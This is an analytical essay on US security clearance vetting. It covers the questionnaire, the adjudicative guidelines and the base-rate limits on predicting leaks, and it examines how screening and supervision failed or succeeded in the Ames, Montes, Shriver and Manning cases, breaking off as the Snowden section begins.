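# Whether background investigations predict or prevent unauthorized disclosure

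## How a clearance is decided and how it might stop a leak

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Officials first conduct a background investigation, gathering the person's history from forms, records and interviews. They then use what they found to decide whether to grant, deny or withdraw the clearance, a step called adjudication. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes two purposes for the process: to help ensure that the federal workforce is trustworthy, and to help prevent unauthorized disclosure, which is giving protected information to someone not entitled to it.

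Several well-known cases cast doubt on the second purpose. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, held a clearance when she leaked. So did Edward Snowden and Reality Winner, who worked for National Security Agency contractors, and Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard. These four were leakers, who disclose to the press, the public or acquaintances, but spies, who disclose to a foreign government, have held clearances too. These cases show that a clearance doesn't guarantee secrecy, but they don't show that it is useless, because nobody can count the disclosures that never happened. Some AI companies now face the same uncertainty, because they let outside experts inspect confidential safety material and have to decide how far to trust them.

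### From the questionnaire to the investigator's report

A defense contractor wants an engineer for a job that involves reading intelligence reports. She needs a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. She cannot apply for it herself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016), a federal agency must sponsor her, and she will face higher standards than someone seeking access to other information classified at the same level. A clearance case begins only when an employee's duties will require access, according to the *FAQs* for contractors' security officers published by the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, and *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO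 testimony to Congress, put its load at around 2 million a year.

The engineer begins with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the Questionnaire for National Security Positions. It asks where she has lived, worked and studied, and about her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, mental health and police record. A newer form has slowly begun to replace it. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs federal vetting reform, counted a little over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026. According to the U.S. Army, applicants at every level generally fill in the same questionnaire, but investigators cover the last 5 years for a Secret clearance and the last 7 to 10 for Top Secret.

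The applicant also signs releases that open her records to investigators, and gives her fingerprints. Answering the questions is formally voluntary, but DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process* warns that she can lose her eligibility if she leaves gaps, and that false answers can lead to removal from the job, a bar on federal service or prosecution.

Investigators then search the records of police forces, courts, employers, schools and creditors. They may question friends, co-workers, landlords, relatives and neighbors to confirm that the engineer lived and worked where she said and to ask about her character. They may also interview her. Because she is seeking Top Secret, investigators also run checks on her spouse or live-in partner. Much of this work depends on her own answers, because investigators go to the places she lists.

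In the spring quarter of 2026, DCSA took an average of 82 days to complete each new investigation in the high-risk tier, which includes Top Secret. The full clearance process takes longer. Czyz testified that in early 2025 agencies needed an average of 206 days for the fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114. DCSA hopes software will help. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a DCSA official on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human.

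Many people start work before the investigation ends. A sponsoring agency may grant interim access once certain parts of the investigation turn up no problems. Across all federal vetting, including for jobs that involve no classified information, about 80 percent of workers begin on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate is uncertain because only about half of agencies had sent in data.

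### The 13 guidelines and the whole person

The investigators' report goes to an adjudicator, who judges it under a single set of criteria for the whole executive branch. Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, a directive in force since June 2017, sets out 13 headings. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, in the role of overseer of clearances.)

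| | Guideline | What the adjudicator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, terrorism, sabotage or the use of force against the government |
| B | Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad that could divide loyalty or give someone leverage |
| C | Foreign preference | Acts that favor another country, such as taking a post in its government, or hiding a foreign passport |
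| D | Sexual behavior | Criminal, compulsive or reckless conduct, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E | Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially lying during the clearance process |
| F | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or taxes, gambling losses, or wealth with no known source |
| G | Alcohol consumption | Drinking that leads to incidents or impairs judgment |
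| H | Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use or misuse of prescription drugs |
| I | Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability; counseling alone does not count against anyone |
| J | Criminal conduct | Offenses, with or without a charge, including a run of minor ones |
| K | Handling protected information | Earlier leaks, careless storage, or looking at material the job did not require |
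| L | Outside activities | Paid or volunteer work that conflicts with security duties |
| M | Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry to computer systems, or moving protected data onto them |

Under each heading, the directive explains the concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify an applicant and conditions that may excuse her. Suppose the engineer has stopped paying her credit card bills. A history of unmet obligations can disqualify her under Guideline F. Under the same guideline, it counts in her favor if she fell behind for reasons largely outside her control, such as a lost job or a medical emergency, and acted responsibly, or if she is keeping to a repayment plan.

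The adjudicator does not add up a score. The directive calls for a judgment of the "whole person", drawing on all reliable information, past and present, favorable and unfavorable. Nine factors guide it:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances around it
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether she took part voluntarily
- whether she has changed since
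- her motive
- whether it leaves her open to pressure
- how likely it is to happen again

An adjudicator can refuse a clearance over a single serious matter or a pattern of smaller ones. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

The directive allows several exceptions, however. An agency may waive a substantial problem when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern. It may attach conditions to a clearance, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. It may also clear someone despite a significant gap in the investigation, for example when nobody interviewed the applicant. An agency cannot waive the ban on clearing current users of illegal drugs.

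Most of the headings concern conduct that has nothing to do with secrets. Debts, drinking or a criminal record matter because they "raise questions" about reliability, trustworthiness and judgment, and a person who lacks those qualities may not protect information. The directive acknowledges that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs. It cites no research for its two stronger claims, that people who are financially overextended are at greater risk of resorting to illegal acts for money and that lying to investigators "may be predictive" of how someone will protect national security.

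### After the decision

If the adjudicator grants the clearance, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, before she sees anything classified. She promises never to pass classified information to anyone without authorization, even after she leaves the job and no longer holds a clearance. She also acknowledges that a breach may be a crime and agrees to give the government any money she earns from one. The Espionage Act, the statute prosecutors have most often used against leakers, allows up to ten years in prison for each count of unlawfully disclosing defense information.

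A clearance makes her eligible to see classified material, but eligibility alone does not give her access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) points out. She must also have a need to know, meaning that her job requires the particular material.

From then on she has to report changes in her life that might affect her eligibility. The government used to repeat the investigation at intervals of several years. DCSA retired those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. It now uses continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance.

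### Five ways a clearance could reduce disclosure

Clearances have five possible benefits. The one usually cited in their defense, keeping out people who would betray a trust, is the only one that depends on predicting what an applicant will do.

Rejecting risky applicants works only if something visible in a person's history is connected with later disclosure. The strength of that connection is called predictive validity, meaning how well a measure taken now forecasts a later outcome in the same people. A criterion can sound sensible and still have very little predictive validity. The accuracy of screening also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that does the thing being screened for. Unauthorized disclosure appears to be rare among cleared people, while debts, divorces and heavy drinking are common. When officials screen for a rare act by looking for common troubles,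 most of those they flag will be false positives, people who would never have disclosed anything. The government has little chance to learn from such mistakes, because applicants it refuses never handle the secrets they might have leaked.

The clearance process may also discourage people from applying. Someone with a hidden foreign tie, or a plan to collect documents, might see the questionnaire and the penalties for lying on it and decide not to apply, so no adjudicator would have to recognize the danger. This effect leaves no record, however, and it may deter suitable people instead. The Performance Accountability Council believes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting, but nobody knows whether any of them would have become leakers.

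The nondisclosure agreement and the criminal law apply to everyone who receives a clearance, reliable or not. An official who is tempted to tell a reporter what she knows may keep quiet because she gave her word, or because she fears being caught and sent to prison. These restraints should work better on careless or self-interested people than on someone who believes that disclosure is a duty and accepts the punishment.

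Reviewing people who already hold clearances depends on noticing changes in their behavior or circumstances. An adjudicator who clears a 22-year-old has to guess how that person will behave over the next decade, whereas a later reviewer can work from an arrest, a sudden debt or a security violation. The reviewer must still judge what an arrest means for the person's future handling of secrets. But the evidence is more recent, and a violation of the rules on classified material is direct evidence of how the person handles it. Review fails when nobody notices the warning sign, or when someone notices it but leaves the person's access in place.

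Finally, a clearance system can limit how many people have access, and therefore how many could disclose information, whatever their character. Judging by official numbers, the United States seems to make modest use of this. About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or for a sensitive position as of October 1, 2022. GAO was still using that government-wide total in December 2025. Some of these people hold sensitive jobs that involve no classified material, so fewer have actual clearances. The count is also rough. When GAO checked 28 population statistics from seven agencies, half were inaccurate and another ten were incomplete. The intelligence director's annual count is public only up to 2019, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

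The total has both fallen and risen. It fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to just over 4 million in 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group that tracks government secrecy. The cuts reduced access by less than these totals suggest. More than 635,000 people came off the rolls in fiscal year 2014, but most had no actual access to classified information, and the number with access fell by 164,000, according to the Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The gap between eligibility and access is still wide. ClearanceJobs reads the Pentagon's latest chart as showing roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, of whom only 2.2 to 2.4 million had access.

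### Predicting and preventing

A clearance system can therefore prevent leaks even if it fails to predict who would leak. An agency that picked its staff by lot and investigated none of them would have a selection process with no predictive validity. It could still suffer few leaks if employees took their nondisclosure agreements seriously, supervisors acted on the first violation, and each employee could open only the files the job required. Conversely, an investigator may identify a real danger, but the agency may waive the concern because it needs the applicant's skills.

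An employer can use agreements, review and limits on access without looking into anyone's past. If these measures provide most of the protection, the months of interviews and record checks add little for their cost. But if the investigation keeps out people who would have disclosed information, no agreement or access rule can fully replace it.

Known leakers and spies offer only a partial test of the clearance system, because each is someone it failed to stop. The first question in each case is whether the 13 guidelines would have justified refusing the clearance, given what the government knew or could have found out at the time. If not, the next question is whether the agreement, later review or tighter limits on access had a realistic chance of preventing the disclosure.

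## Ames, Montes and Shriver: what entry checks and polygraphs missed and caught

US officials screened Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Glenn Shriver, all of whom worked with a foreign intelligence service. Ames had worked full time at the CIA for 23 years before he sold anything to the Soviet Union. Montes agreed to help Cuba before she found a job at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Shriver had already taken money from Chinese intelligence officers when he applied to the CIA. An entry check could therefore, in principle, have uncovered Montes's and Shriver's foreign ties, but Ames had none to find when he joined.

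### Ames: a clean start and unexplained money

Ames was 20 when the CIA vetted him in 1962. He took a polygraph test, which records breathing, sweating and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. During the test he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle, and he passed. The background investigation ended in May and found nothing against him in police records, although he had been arrested for intoxication in Washington in April. A better investigation would have found the arrest and shown that he drank too much. Today's guidelines treat drinking as a concern, but two youthful episodes would hardly justify refusing him.

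The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) lists many later warnings about Ames. He left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. He drank heavily at several posts. In Mexico City he began an affair with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat and paid CIA source, and broke the rules by not reporting it. When he decided to marry her, counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to less sensitive work, but he stayed where he was. In 31 years he never received an official reprimand. These warnings were reason enough to limit his access, but they didn't identify him as a future spy. By his own account, other officers in his directorate had much worse drinking problems.

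In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, Ames walked into the Soviet Embassy and offered information for $50,000. He later said his finances had not been truly desperate. That June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. The CIA then lost nearly all its agents working against the Soviet Union, ten of whom were executed.

The CIA gave Ames a routine polygraph in May 1986, his first in ten years. The examiner asked about unauthorized disclosure, money and contacts with foreign intelligence. Ames reacted when asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said that he worked on recruiting Soviets and worried that they might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this and passed him. FBI specialists who reread the charts in 1993 saw signs of deception on that question and on disclosure of classified material,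 though by then the FBI suspected him.

Ames said that he might never have started spying if he had known he would have to take the polygraph. That is some evidence that polygraphs deter spying, although it comes from a convicted spy looking back. He also said that passing gave him confidence.

Many colleagues noticed Ames's wealth. In Rome, one officer thought his spending "blatantly excessive", and the security officer there raised it with the senior CIA officer. Ames had let people believe that his wife's family was rich. In November 1989, a colleague who knew it was not reported him. An investigator found that Ames, who earned less than $70,000 a year, had bought a $540,000 house with no mortgage on record. Treasury records showed three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. When he returned, he worked on other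 leads.

The CIA reinvestigated Ames in early 1991. Co-workers said he had bought his house with cash, left his safe open and lived better than his salary could explain. The security officer who assessed their statements saw no counterintelligence concern. The findings reached the Office of Security on April 12, the day of Ames's next polygraph, and nobody gave them to the examiner before the test.

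The examiner asked whether Ames was concealing financial *difficulties*. Ames had a fortune, so he could comfortably say no. But he showed deception when asked about hidden contacts with foreigners, and the examiner stopped the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote that Ames was probably not a spy, but expressed some doubt "because of the money situation".

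The polygraph pass did harm because investigators took it, together with the reinvestigation, as "a clean bill of health". They put the inquiry on hold after an officer in Bogotá reported that Ames's in-laws seemed prosperous. Ames had prepared a notarized letter presenting the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, but no one asked him about it.

An earlier case helps explain their caution. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee in the same division who struggled with polygraphs and spent far more than the job paid. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The agency took the employee off sensitive operations anyway, but the investigation proved unrelated to the lost agents. The employee was a false positive who looked more suspicious than Ames based on spending and polygraphs.

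A joint CIA and FBI team, formed to find out who had betrayed the agents, finally used bank records to distinguish Ames from people with innocent explanations. The team obtained his records in 1992 and matched many of his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then watched him, searched his trash and home, and arrested him in February 1994.

### Montes: recruited between two investigations

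Ana Montes's first clearance was probably sound, because Cuba had not yet approached her. She joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in December 1979, and the FBI investigated her a few months later. People who knew her called her loyal and very moral, and officials found her eligible for TS/SCI.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traces Montes's recruitment to 1984, when she was a graduate student at Johns Hopkins, angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A classmate working for Cuba introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and she agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she traveled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague, and that June she applied to DIA. Her lawyer later said the Cubans had steered her to DIA and helped with the application. Montes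 insisted that applying was her own idea, but she admitted that she wanted access to secrets she could pass on.

Ana Montes started work at DIA in September 1985 with an interim Top Secret clearance, before the agency had investigated her. DIA then waived the usual requirements for SCI access, relying partly on the FBI's 1980 investigation. That investigation may have been accurate at the time, but Cuba recruited her after it was done.

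DIA finished its own background investigation of Montes in June 1986. When the investigator asked about her loyalty, she said she had never supported overthrowing the government and had a right to criticize its policies. This was a fair answer, since most of her fellow students and professors shared her views on Nicaragua, and opposing a policy is poor evidence of espionage. She took the interview as a warning to keep her opinions to herself.

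The investigation also raised concerns about falsification. Montes's application claimed a master's degree that Johns Hopkins did not award until 1988. Officials could not agree whether the security office or the personnel office should handle her conduct, and neither took formal action. Today's Guideline E covers such dishonesty, so DIA had grounds to refuse her. But refusing her for it would have stopped a Cuban agent only by accident, since many harmless applicants have the same fault.

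Montes's first reinvestigation, in 1991, caught her in another old lie. She admitted giving a false date for what appears to have been drug use, but denied any involvement with a hostile intelligence service. A reviewer remarked on her tendency to "twist the truth", but thought action was unlikely because the deception was six years old. A few months later she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, photographed the investigative reports and gave them to the Cubans.

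She also passed a DIA polygraph. Pentagon rules limited such tests to a few questions, including whether the person had committed espionage, had given classified material to anyone unauthorized, or had unauthorized contact with a foreign government. Truthful answers would have exposed her. The inspector general concluded that she had beaten the test and urged that examiners get more training in detecting countermeasures, the techniques people use to defeat a polygraph.

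In April 1996 a co-worker reported Montes. Cuba had recently shot down aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group, and he suspected that she had helped Cuba shape the American reaction. He pointed to her views on Cuba policy and to a meeting she had arranged the day before the attack. A DIA agent interviewed her that November. Her answers matched what other witnesses said, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation. A routine reinvestigation under way at the same time found no concerns.

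Financial checks had little chance of exposing Montes, who lived modestly and said she would have refused payment from Cuba. By the late 1990s the FBI was hunting for an unidentified Cuban agent, and one of its main clues was a trip to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. It first thought the agent worked at the CIA. A search of military flight records led nowhere, partly because the Air Force routinely destroyed them after six months. DIA investigators focused on her in September 2000 and persuaded the FBI that she fitted the profile. Agents arrested her a year later, after more than 16 years of spying. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the inspector general that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

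### Shriver: stopped before he had access

Glenn Shriver, a Michigan college graduate who spoke Mandarin, never obtained any secrets to pass on. The facts he admitted when he pleaded guilty in October 2010 show how a foreign service can recruit someone and then try to place him inside an agency. While living in Shanghai in 2004, he answered an advertisement for someone to write a paper on US relations with China. The people he met through it turned out to be Chinese intelligence officers, who encouraged him to seek a government job that would give him access to classified information.

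Shriver failed the State Department's Foreign Service exam twice, but the officers paid him anyway. In 2007 he applied to the CIA's clandestine service and collected another $40,000, bringing the total to about $70,000. The CIA called him to Washington for final processing in 2010. He denied on its questionnaire that he had had any contact with a foreign government or its representatives in the previous seven years, though he had met the officers about 20 times. He also left out the trip to China on which he had collected the $40,000, and he lied again in a series of screening interviews. The FBI arrested him that June, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

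Shriver's case should count fully as a success for entry screening. Ames and Montes each did damage for years, whereas Shriver never started work at the CIA. The screening also constrained him before anyone accused him. He told a Chinese officer that he couldn't travel to another meeting because the trip might make his background investigators suspicious.

It is less certain which part of the process caught Shriver. The Justice Department's plea announcement described his lies but did not explain what first made officials doubt him. It might have been a polygraph, an interview, his travel records or a tip from an intelligence source. If it was a tip, the questionnaire and interviews mainly helped prove the case. Even then, the CIA benefited from finishing its checks before giving him access.

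### Why Montes got through

Someone like Shriver is easier to catch through entry screening than someone like Ames. Shriver's meetings, payments and travel had already happened when he applied, so officials could ask about them and check his answers. To screen out Ames in 1962, officials would have had to predict his divorce, his debts and his decision to spy more than two decades later.

Like Shriver, Montes was already a foreign agent when she applied to DIA, having worked with the Cubans for about six months. But she faced a weaker check and had left less evidence, since no payments linked her to the Cubans. DIA gave her access before investigating her. Unlike the CIA, it did not polygraph applicants, and she knew that. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended that DIA start polygraphing applicants for every job requiring Top Secret access. But Montes later passed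 a polygraph while she was an active spy, so an entry test might not have stopped her either.

A polygraph requirement might have kept Montes from applying. The inspector general cited four other spies who feared that a polygraph would expose them and would not have sought a job that required one. One was the Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard. But deterring such applicants may only move the problem, because a foreign intelligence service can send its recruit to an agency with easier checks.

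A polygraph can also identify a problem employee too late, after he has learned valuable secrets. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and briefed him on its Moscow operations before a 1983 polygraph drew out admissions that made him seem unsuitable. The agency fired him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew bitter and gave what he knew to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

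Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 cases for the Pentagon and concluded that very few people seek access intending to spy, as Shriver did. They favored putting more effort into reviewing employees who already hold clearances. But they found at least six Americans who kept their clearances through a security screening while spying. More frequent reviews would have done little to catch Ames unless someone had also investigated his finances.

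Physical controls did not depend on judging anyone's character, but they had limits. Ames carried pounds of documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer inspected packages. Random searches would have made that much riskier. DIA did search bags, and Montes never took a classified document home. She memorized what she read and wrote it down later. She also kept her computer searches to subjects she could justify as part of her job, so a stricter need-to-know rule would still have let her see most of what she gave to Cuba.

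## Chelsea Manning: warning signs that appeared after the clearance

Chelsea Manning took material far outside the scope of her job as a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, whereas Ana Montes mostly passed on material that her job entitled her to read. Manning copied more than 700,000 documents and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret records. Her supervisors saw her in serious distress for most of a year before the Army arrested her. They sent her to therapy and wrote memos about her, but nobody moved to revoke her clearance.

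### From enlistment to release

Manning began active service on September 26, 2007, aged 19. Her clearance file, which prosecutors attached to their *Prosecution Motion for Preliminary Ruling on Admissibility of Evidence* (2012), shows that the Army gave her interim eligibility for sensitive compartmented information on October 17, three weeks after she joined, based on a records check that took six days. The full background investigation ended on January 15, 2008, and adjudicators granted final eligibility in October 2008. In January 2009 her brigade at Fort Drum, New York, nominated her for access, and she signed the nondisclosure agreements.

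Manning deployed to Iraq in October 2009. According to HuffPost, the two sides at her court-martial disagreed about whether she first sent material to WikiLeaks around Thanksgiving 2009 or January 2010. She eventually sent military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, State Department cables, assessments of Guantánamo detainees, and video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed civilians.

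The Army arrested Manning in May 2010. A military judge convicted her on July 30, 2013, of 20 counts, including six under the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years in prison that August. She then announced that she is a woman, so she appears as Bradley in earlier records and testimony. President Obama commuted her sentence in January 2017, and she left the prison at Fort Leavenworth that May, as Leopold reported for BuzzFeed News.

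### What an investigator could have known

When adjudicators made their final decision in October 2008, they could have known that:

- Manning was 20, with little adult history to examine.
- Her mother was from the United Kingdom, a close ally.
- She had had a difficult childhood. Her lawyers later said that her mother was an alcoholic and that Manning had largely raised herself.
- She had struggled in basic training, taking six months to finish a 10-week course, according to The Washington Times (2013).

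Manning's unit ran its own checks in January 2009, requesting a review of her medical records and a search of local military police files. A screening form covered any police trouble, counseling, drug use, drinking incidents, debts, foreign ties or grounds for blackmail since her last investigation, and she appears to have answered no to every question. The brigade's security manager certified that there was no known reason to deny her access and promised to immediately report any that came to light.

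### What supervisors saw

The unit could have kept that promise by filing a report of derogatory information, which soldiers called a "derog". Manning could have lost her clearance over such a report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army neglected to address Bradley Manning's instability, defense says* (2013). Officers could also have barred her from the secure facility where the analysts worked.

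The signs below come from court-martial testimony and an Army investigation led by Lieutenant General Robert Caslen. Unnamed officials described his findings to reporters, and *Investigations* (O'Brien, 2012) collects the reporters' accounts.

- **Fort Drum, before deployment.** Manning threw chairs at colleagues and shouted at soldiers who outranked her. Her direct supervisor advised against taking her to Iraq, and so did a mental health specialist. The supervisor's advice reached officers who could have left her behind. They took her because the unit was short of analysts, and they hoped to deal with her discipline in Iraq.
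- **Summer 2009.** She had an angry outburst after missing a formation and another when a superior disciplined her for losing her room key. Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, who was responsible for discipline in her section, described her behavior in memos to mental health workers. Supervisors referred her to therapy in August. They treated her behavior as a medical problem, and Adkins did not recommend suspending her clearance.
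- **December 2009.** During a reprimand for lateness, she flipped over a table with two computers on it. Chief Warrant Officer Joshua Ehresman thought she was heading for a weapons rack and restrained her. Adkins removed the firing bolt from her rifle but let her keep working. Chief Warrant Officer Kyle Balonek and other supervisors knew about the incident and could have filed a derog. They decided that she needed counseling instead.
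- **April 2010.** Manning told a superior officer that a video of a helicopter attack looked like one she had seen on a classified website. WikiLeaks had published its helicopter video that month. The remark bore directly on classified material, but no one is known to have reviewed her access because of it.
- **April 24, 2010.** She emailed Adkins a photo of herself in a wig and makeup and wrote about the pain of hiding what she called her problem. Two days later he wrote a memo for the record about her blank stares and her habit of stopping in mid-sentence. He did not send it to a superior. He also kept the email from his commanders, saying later that he feared the photo would circulate. News accounts of his testimony put the delay at anything from one month to about seven.
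- **May 2010.** Adkins found her curled up on a storeroom floor with a knife beside her. She had carved "I want" into a chair. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Sergeant Skewered on Pic of Manning in Women's Wear*, he talked with her for nearly an hour and sent her back to her shift, believing she was stable enough to work. Hours later she punched Specialist Jihrleah Showman in the face. Her superiors then banned her from the workplace, but the Army's records still listed her Top Secret and SCI access on May 26.

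### Why she kept her access

Adkins mainly blamed a shortage of staff. A heart attack had kept one soldier in the section from deploying, and he felt he could not leave a second behind, especially for a health problem that was not physical. Global News' *Manning's 'mental instability' ideally would have blocked deployment, but Army needed skills* quoted him as saying that "in a perfect world" he would have left Manning behind to get regular care. Once in Iraq, he chose not to file a derog because he wanted enough analysts to assess the threat from Shia militias, according to Space War. He also hoped therapy would work.

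This arrangement gave the decision to the people with the most to lose from it. If Adkins reported Manning and she lost her clearance, his section would be short an analyst mid-deployment, while the risk of keeping her fell mostly on others. An official outside the section would have had less reason to weigh her usefulness against the warning signs, but could act only on what the section reported.

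According to a witness list that O'Brien reproduced in *Witness*, the defense expected Adkins to testify that he had drafted three memos about Manning's behavioral health over several months, but had told nobody who could have made sure she got the help she needed. In one memo he called her instability "a constant source of concern". A security official reading that might well have asked whether she should be handling secrets, but the memos went to therapists, whose job was to treat her.

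Balonek's name is on the January 2009 request for Manning's medical records, so he knew something about how the Army had vetted her. The defense said he would testify that the unit had formally put him in charge of starting derogs, but that he never carried out those duties. It also expected him to say he had warned Adkins in the summer of 2009 that Manning's emotional problems made her ill-suited to military service. On the stand, however, he compared the December outburst to a "temper tantrum" and said it hadn't seemed serious enough for a derog.

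Showman was also worried. She told Manning not to deploy and was "furious" to find her on the roster, Courthouse News reported. Several people therefore knew that something was wrong, as colleagues of Ames and Montes had. One official described what happened in Iraq as a "comedy of errors", with each commander assuming that someone else was dealing with Manning's problems. The Army took action against 15 people after Caslen's investigation, and a board reduced Adkins in rank. The Air Force Inspector General (2023) found a similar failure to pass on warnings in Jack Teixeira's unit.

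### Gender identity and mental health

Captain Steven Lim, who took over the intelligence section in February 2010, told Adkins that he should have removed Manning from the secure facility as soon as he received the April email. At the time, the military barred gay people from serving openly and excluded transgender people altogether. The photo could have ended her career under those rules, but it was not evidence that she would disclose secrets. Her supervisors had better reasons to act, including the violence in December and the knife in May, and could have acted on them without knowing anything about her gender.

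The ban probably made supervisors' work harder. A soldier in Manning's position risked her career by being honest about what was troubling her, and a sergeant who wanted to keep her had a reason to hide what she told him.

Her mental health doesn't explain the leak either. Manning said she wanted to start a debate about American diplomacy and warfare, and Courthouse News noted that she denied acting for mental health reasons. At sentencing, her lawyers emphasized her distress to try to reduce her punishment and show that the Army shared the blame. The distress was real, and several witnesses described it. But many soldiers seek counseling, and treating that as a sign of disloyalty would discourage them from getting it.

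### Open files and rewritable discs

Manning's clearance got her into the secure facility, but the computers there made it possible to take so much. The files were on SIPRNet, a network the Pentagon uses to share material classified up to Secret. Manning's job was to analyze militias around Baghdad, but she could use the network to read cables from embassies across the world and files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. A strict need-to-know rule would have kept her away from most of the cables and prisoner files, though probably not from the reports on Iraq.

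Someone with only a Secret clearance could also have used SIPRNet. If adjudicators had refused Manning a TS/SCI clearance but left her with a lower one, she could not have kept her job as an analyst, but she might still have reached the files.

Manning copied the documents onto rewritable discs, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, which cited the Army's report on the case. Disabling the disc drives would have made this much harder without requiring anyone to judge her character. Caslen's investigators found that her immediate supervisors had not followed the procedures for securing the facility. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the brigade's computer security, told investigators that his staff had "just enough knowledge to screw things up". He later received a letter faulting him for not ensuring that the facility was properly certified.

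The Army was also slow to start watching what people did on its networks. It did not formally set up a program to monitor and audit user activity until July 31, 2013, the day after Manning's conviction and more than three years after her arrest. Aftergood (2013) wrote in *Army Establishes Insider Threat Program* that even then the program was a pending initiative rather than a working system.

The authorities learned that Manning was the source after she confided in Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had contacted online, and he reported her. No supervisor, security officer or computer system had identified her before then.

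### Whether a better investigation would have stopped her

A more thorough background investigation would probably not have prevented the leak. Investigators might have learned more about Manning's home life, and adjudicators could have asked about her slow progress through basic training, which overlapped with their review. But a hard childhood and a poor start in the Army are weak grounds for refusing a clearance.

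The Army's investigators seem to have agreed. One unnamed official said they did not fault the decisions to recruit and clear her, and believed that something had happened in her personal life after she joined. The Washington Free Beacon's account of the released report is harsher, citing lapses in security and personnel procedures that let Manning stay in the service and gain access to classified documents. The two accounts are compatible if the lapses came after the clearance decision, when her unit took her to Iraq and let her keep working.

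Her motive also makes it doubtful that better screening would have helped. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Pentagon research center, counts Manning among the leakers who strongly objected to something they saw at work. In 2007 she had not yet read the files she later leaked, so no investigator could have asked how she felt about them.

In her 2015 thesis, *Unauthorized Disclosure*, Sims, a security specialist at Homeland Security, argues that managers should watch for changes in attitude and behavior after the entry check. She found disgruntlement in 10 of the 11 cases she studied, but all 11 people had disclosed secrets. Without a comparison group of disgruntled employees who kept secrets, managers can't use the finding to estimate how likely an unhappy analyst is to leak.

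Acting on what supervisors saw later would have had a much better chance of stopping Manning. Leaving her at Fort Drum might not have been enough if she had kept her clearance and network access. Suspending her access after the December outburst would probably have prevented most of the damage, because on either side's timeline she had not yet sent the war reports, the cables, the detainee files or the Baghdad video. The video was already public by the time of the April email.

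Her outbursts did not necessarily predict a leak. Prosecutors argued that it was not unusual for the Army to deploy a soldier with emotional troubles, and presumably most such soldiers never disclosed anything. But her supervisors had good reason to suspend her access to classified files even without foreseeing a leak, because Adkins doubted her stability enough to disable her rifle.

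## Edward Snowden: a poor investigation and whether a good one would have mattered

An investigator could have found more in Edward Snowden's past than in Chelsea Manning's. In 2011 a private company reinvestigated him without speaking to anyone at the CIA, where he had repeatedly clashed with managers. Two years later he gave journalists a vast collection of National Security Agency (NSA) files, many of them about surveillance of phone and internet traffic. Official reviews have since recorded much of what the company missed.

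### From a reception desk to NSA Hawaii

The fullest public account of Snowden's career is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), but it should be read with some caution. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden. They learned what his co-workers and supervisors thought from officials who had read reports of interviews with those people, and the government blacked out much of the text before publishing it. Barton Gellman, who was also not neutral because he was one of four journalists who received Snowden's files, called the committee's summary dishonest in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*.

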